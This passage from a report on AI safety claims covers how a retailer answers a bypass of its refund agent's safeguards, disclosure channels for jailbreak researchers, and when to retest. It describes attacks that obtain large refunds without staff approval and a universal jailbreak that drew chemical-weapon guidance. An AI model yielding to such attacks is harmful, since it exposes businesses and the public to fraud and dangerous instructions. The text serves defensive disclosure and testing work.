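The order can change. Handing refunds back to staff is cheap and easy to reverse, so the retailer should do it as soon as the report looks credible, even before anyone has reproduced the attack. Suspending Fable 5 cut off all its users for more than two weeks, so the case for establishing the severity first was much stronger. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy for developers, ties the deadlines for reporting serious incidents to their severity. The retailer could set repair deadlines the same way, allowing hours for an attack that anyone can copy and weeks for one that needs rare skills.

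Step six takes the most discipline, because a repair that blocks the original email can seem proven even if variants of that email still work. The engineers should see some families of variants while they work on the repair, and the testers should withhold others until it is finished. If 59 independent variants from the withheld families all fail, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 such variants would work, but this doesn't cover attacks that exploit a different weakness.

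The retailer also has to run genuine complaints through the agent again, because the filter barely met its limit on wrongful blocking. A repair that makes the filter even slightly stricter could stop the attack but block too many genuine complaints, making that part of the claim false. Anthropic faced the same trade-off with its new classifier.

### Amending or withdrawing the claim

If the bypass works within the limits of the threat model, the retailer should suspend its claim as soon as it has reproduced the attack, even though the claim allows one successful campaign in ten. The researcher's report alone can't establish the success rate, because people who tried and failed don't report it. But the thief in the threat model reads published research, so once the technique is public, that thief's chance of success is roughly the technique's reliability.

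If the bypass needs a staff login, the claim stands because it never covered dishonest employees, but the insurer should still hear about the bypass. If the attack works only in Polish, the retailer could narrow the claim to English emails, provided it also stops the agent from handling emails in other languages. Otherwise, the narrower claim would be accurate but the attack would still work.

Repairing the filter or the payment software ends the claim anyway, because the claim lapses when either changes. The retailer then needs a new claim with new evidence. Until it has one, a short notice to the insurer would do:

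> On 10 May we confirmed an attack that obtains refunds above 200 pounds without staff approval. We have suspended our claim of 1 March. Staff now issue all such refunds by hand. We will send a new claim, or withdraw this one permanently, by 30 June.

An operator can withdraw a claim and still keep the system running. The agent can go on handling small refunds while the retailer makes no claim about large ones. In the Fable 5 dispute, arguing about whether the safeguards had failed also meant arguing about whether hundreds of millions of people could use the model, which gave both sides a reason to overstate their case.

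### Channels for outside researchers

The researcher in this example helped the retailer by writing to it. Barton-Cooper, who has found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describe how hard it is to make such reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted signs that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

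OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both run bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A researcher has to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the finding by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's programme forbids participants from discussing even repaired jailbreaks without consent. It is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models is allowed to warn the other companies.

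Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without such an agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference in openness to outside pressure after the suspension, since the biological risks are no less severe.

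Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case gives them some support, since Anthropic had a working classifier within three weeks, but that result was for a single technique.

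Companies may also have reason to avoid reports because a record that a developer knew about a danger could help someone who later sues it for negligence. A better reason for secrecy is that publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes the flaw would give it to criminals. That justifies an embargo of weeks or months, but hardly a permanent ban on publication.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

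- Limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period, and could warn governments and other affected developers at any time.
- Publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, with an appeal to an independent expert and published figures on how often the company overrules one.
- Keep reporting channels open all year and for many kinds of harm.
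- Share jailbreak data and repairs with other developers routinely. The Frontier Model Forum has already brokered an agreement for this among its members.

Later, they would like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, and notify all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at once. It would set an embargo, pay and credit the finder, and publish how long each company took to fix the problem. Their model is CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

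The embargo is probably the plan's hardest problem. If five companies need different amounts of time to fix a jailbreak, the clearinghouse must either wait for the slowest or publish while some models are still exposed. It would also be a target for theft because it would hold working, unrepaired jailbreaks. Still, researchers who have nowhere to report a jailbreak may post it online or sell it without any embargo.

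The retailer can set up a simple reporting channel by publishing an address and promising not to take legal action against people who test only on their own orders, return any money they obtain, and give the retailer time to fix the problem. If the attack got past the model's training, the retailer should also tell the model's developer, because other customers rent the same model. The retailer's contract should require the developer to warn it about such attacks too.

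### Changes that should trigger a retest

The retailer can list in advance the changes that will require new tests, which is better than waiting for a bypass report to learn that the evidence is out of date.

| Change | Example for the refund agent | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer replaces version 4.2 | The whole claim, starting with all stored attacks |
| New safeguard settings | The developer adjusts a filter on its own servers | Stored attacks and genuine complaints |
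| New tools | The agent can now issue gift cards | Campaigns aimed at the new tool, and whether the payment limit covers it |
| New users | The retailer opens to business customers with orders of 5,000 pounds | The threat model first, because a thief has more to gain |
| New class of attack | Researchers publish a technique that none of the testers used | New campaigns by testers who know it |
| Stronger attackers | AI models can search for weaknesses cheaply | The limits on skill, time and money, then campaigns with the new tools |

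Changes to safeguard settings are the easiest to miss. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test of how often Fable's classifier blocks harmless academic questions, warns that its results may go out of date because the developer can retune the classifier without changing the model. Resending a small set of stored attacks and ordinary complaints every week would catch the larger changes.

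A more capable model needs a retest even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes developers' policies as setting capability thresholds that trigger more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. Attackers' tools need the same attention. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The thief in the retailer's threat model has 500 pounds, and a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost 168 dollars. The thief would still need a comparable model without safeguards, but 500 pounds, which used to cover a few cheap orders, may soon also pay for a skilled automated attacker.

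A full retest of thirty new campaigns costs 48,000 pounds, which the retailer can't pay every time the developer updates the model. Ten campaigns would cost 16,000 pounds and, if none found a bypass, would support a limit of about 26%. The retailer could then make this weaker claim for a few months while staff issue the large refunds. It could also pay the developer to keep the old model available for longer, if that costs less than the testing.
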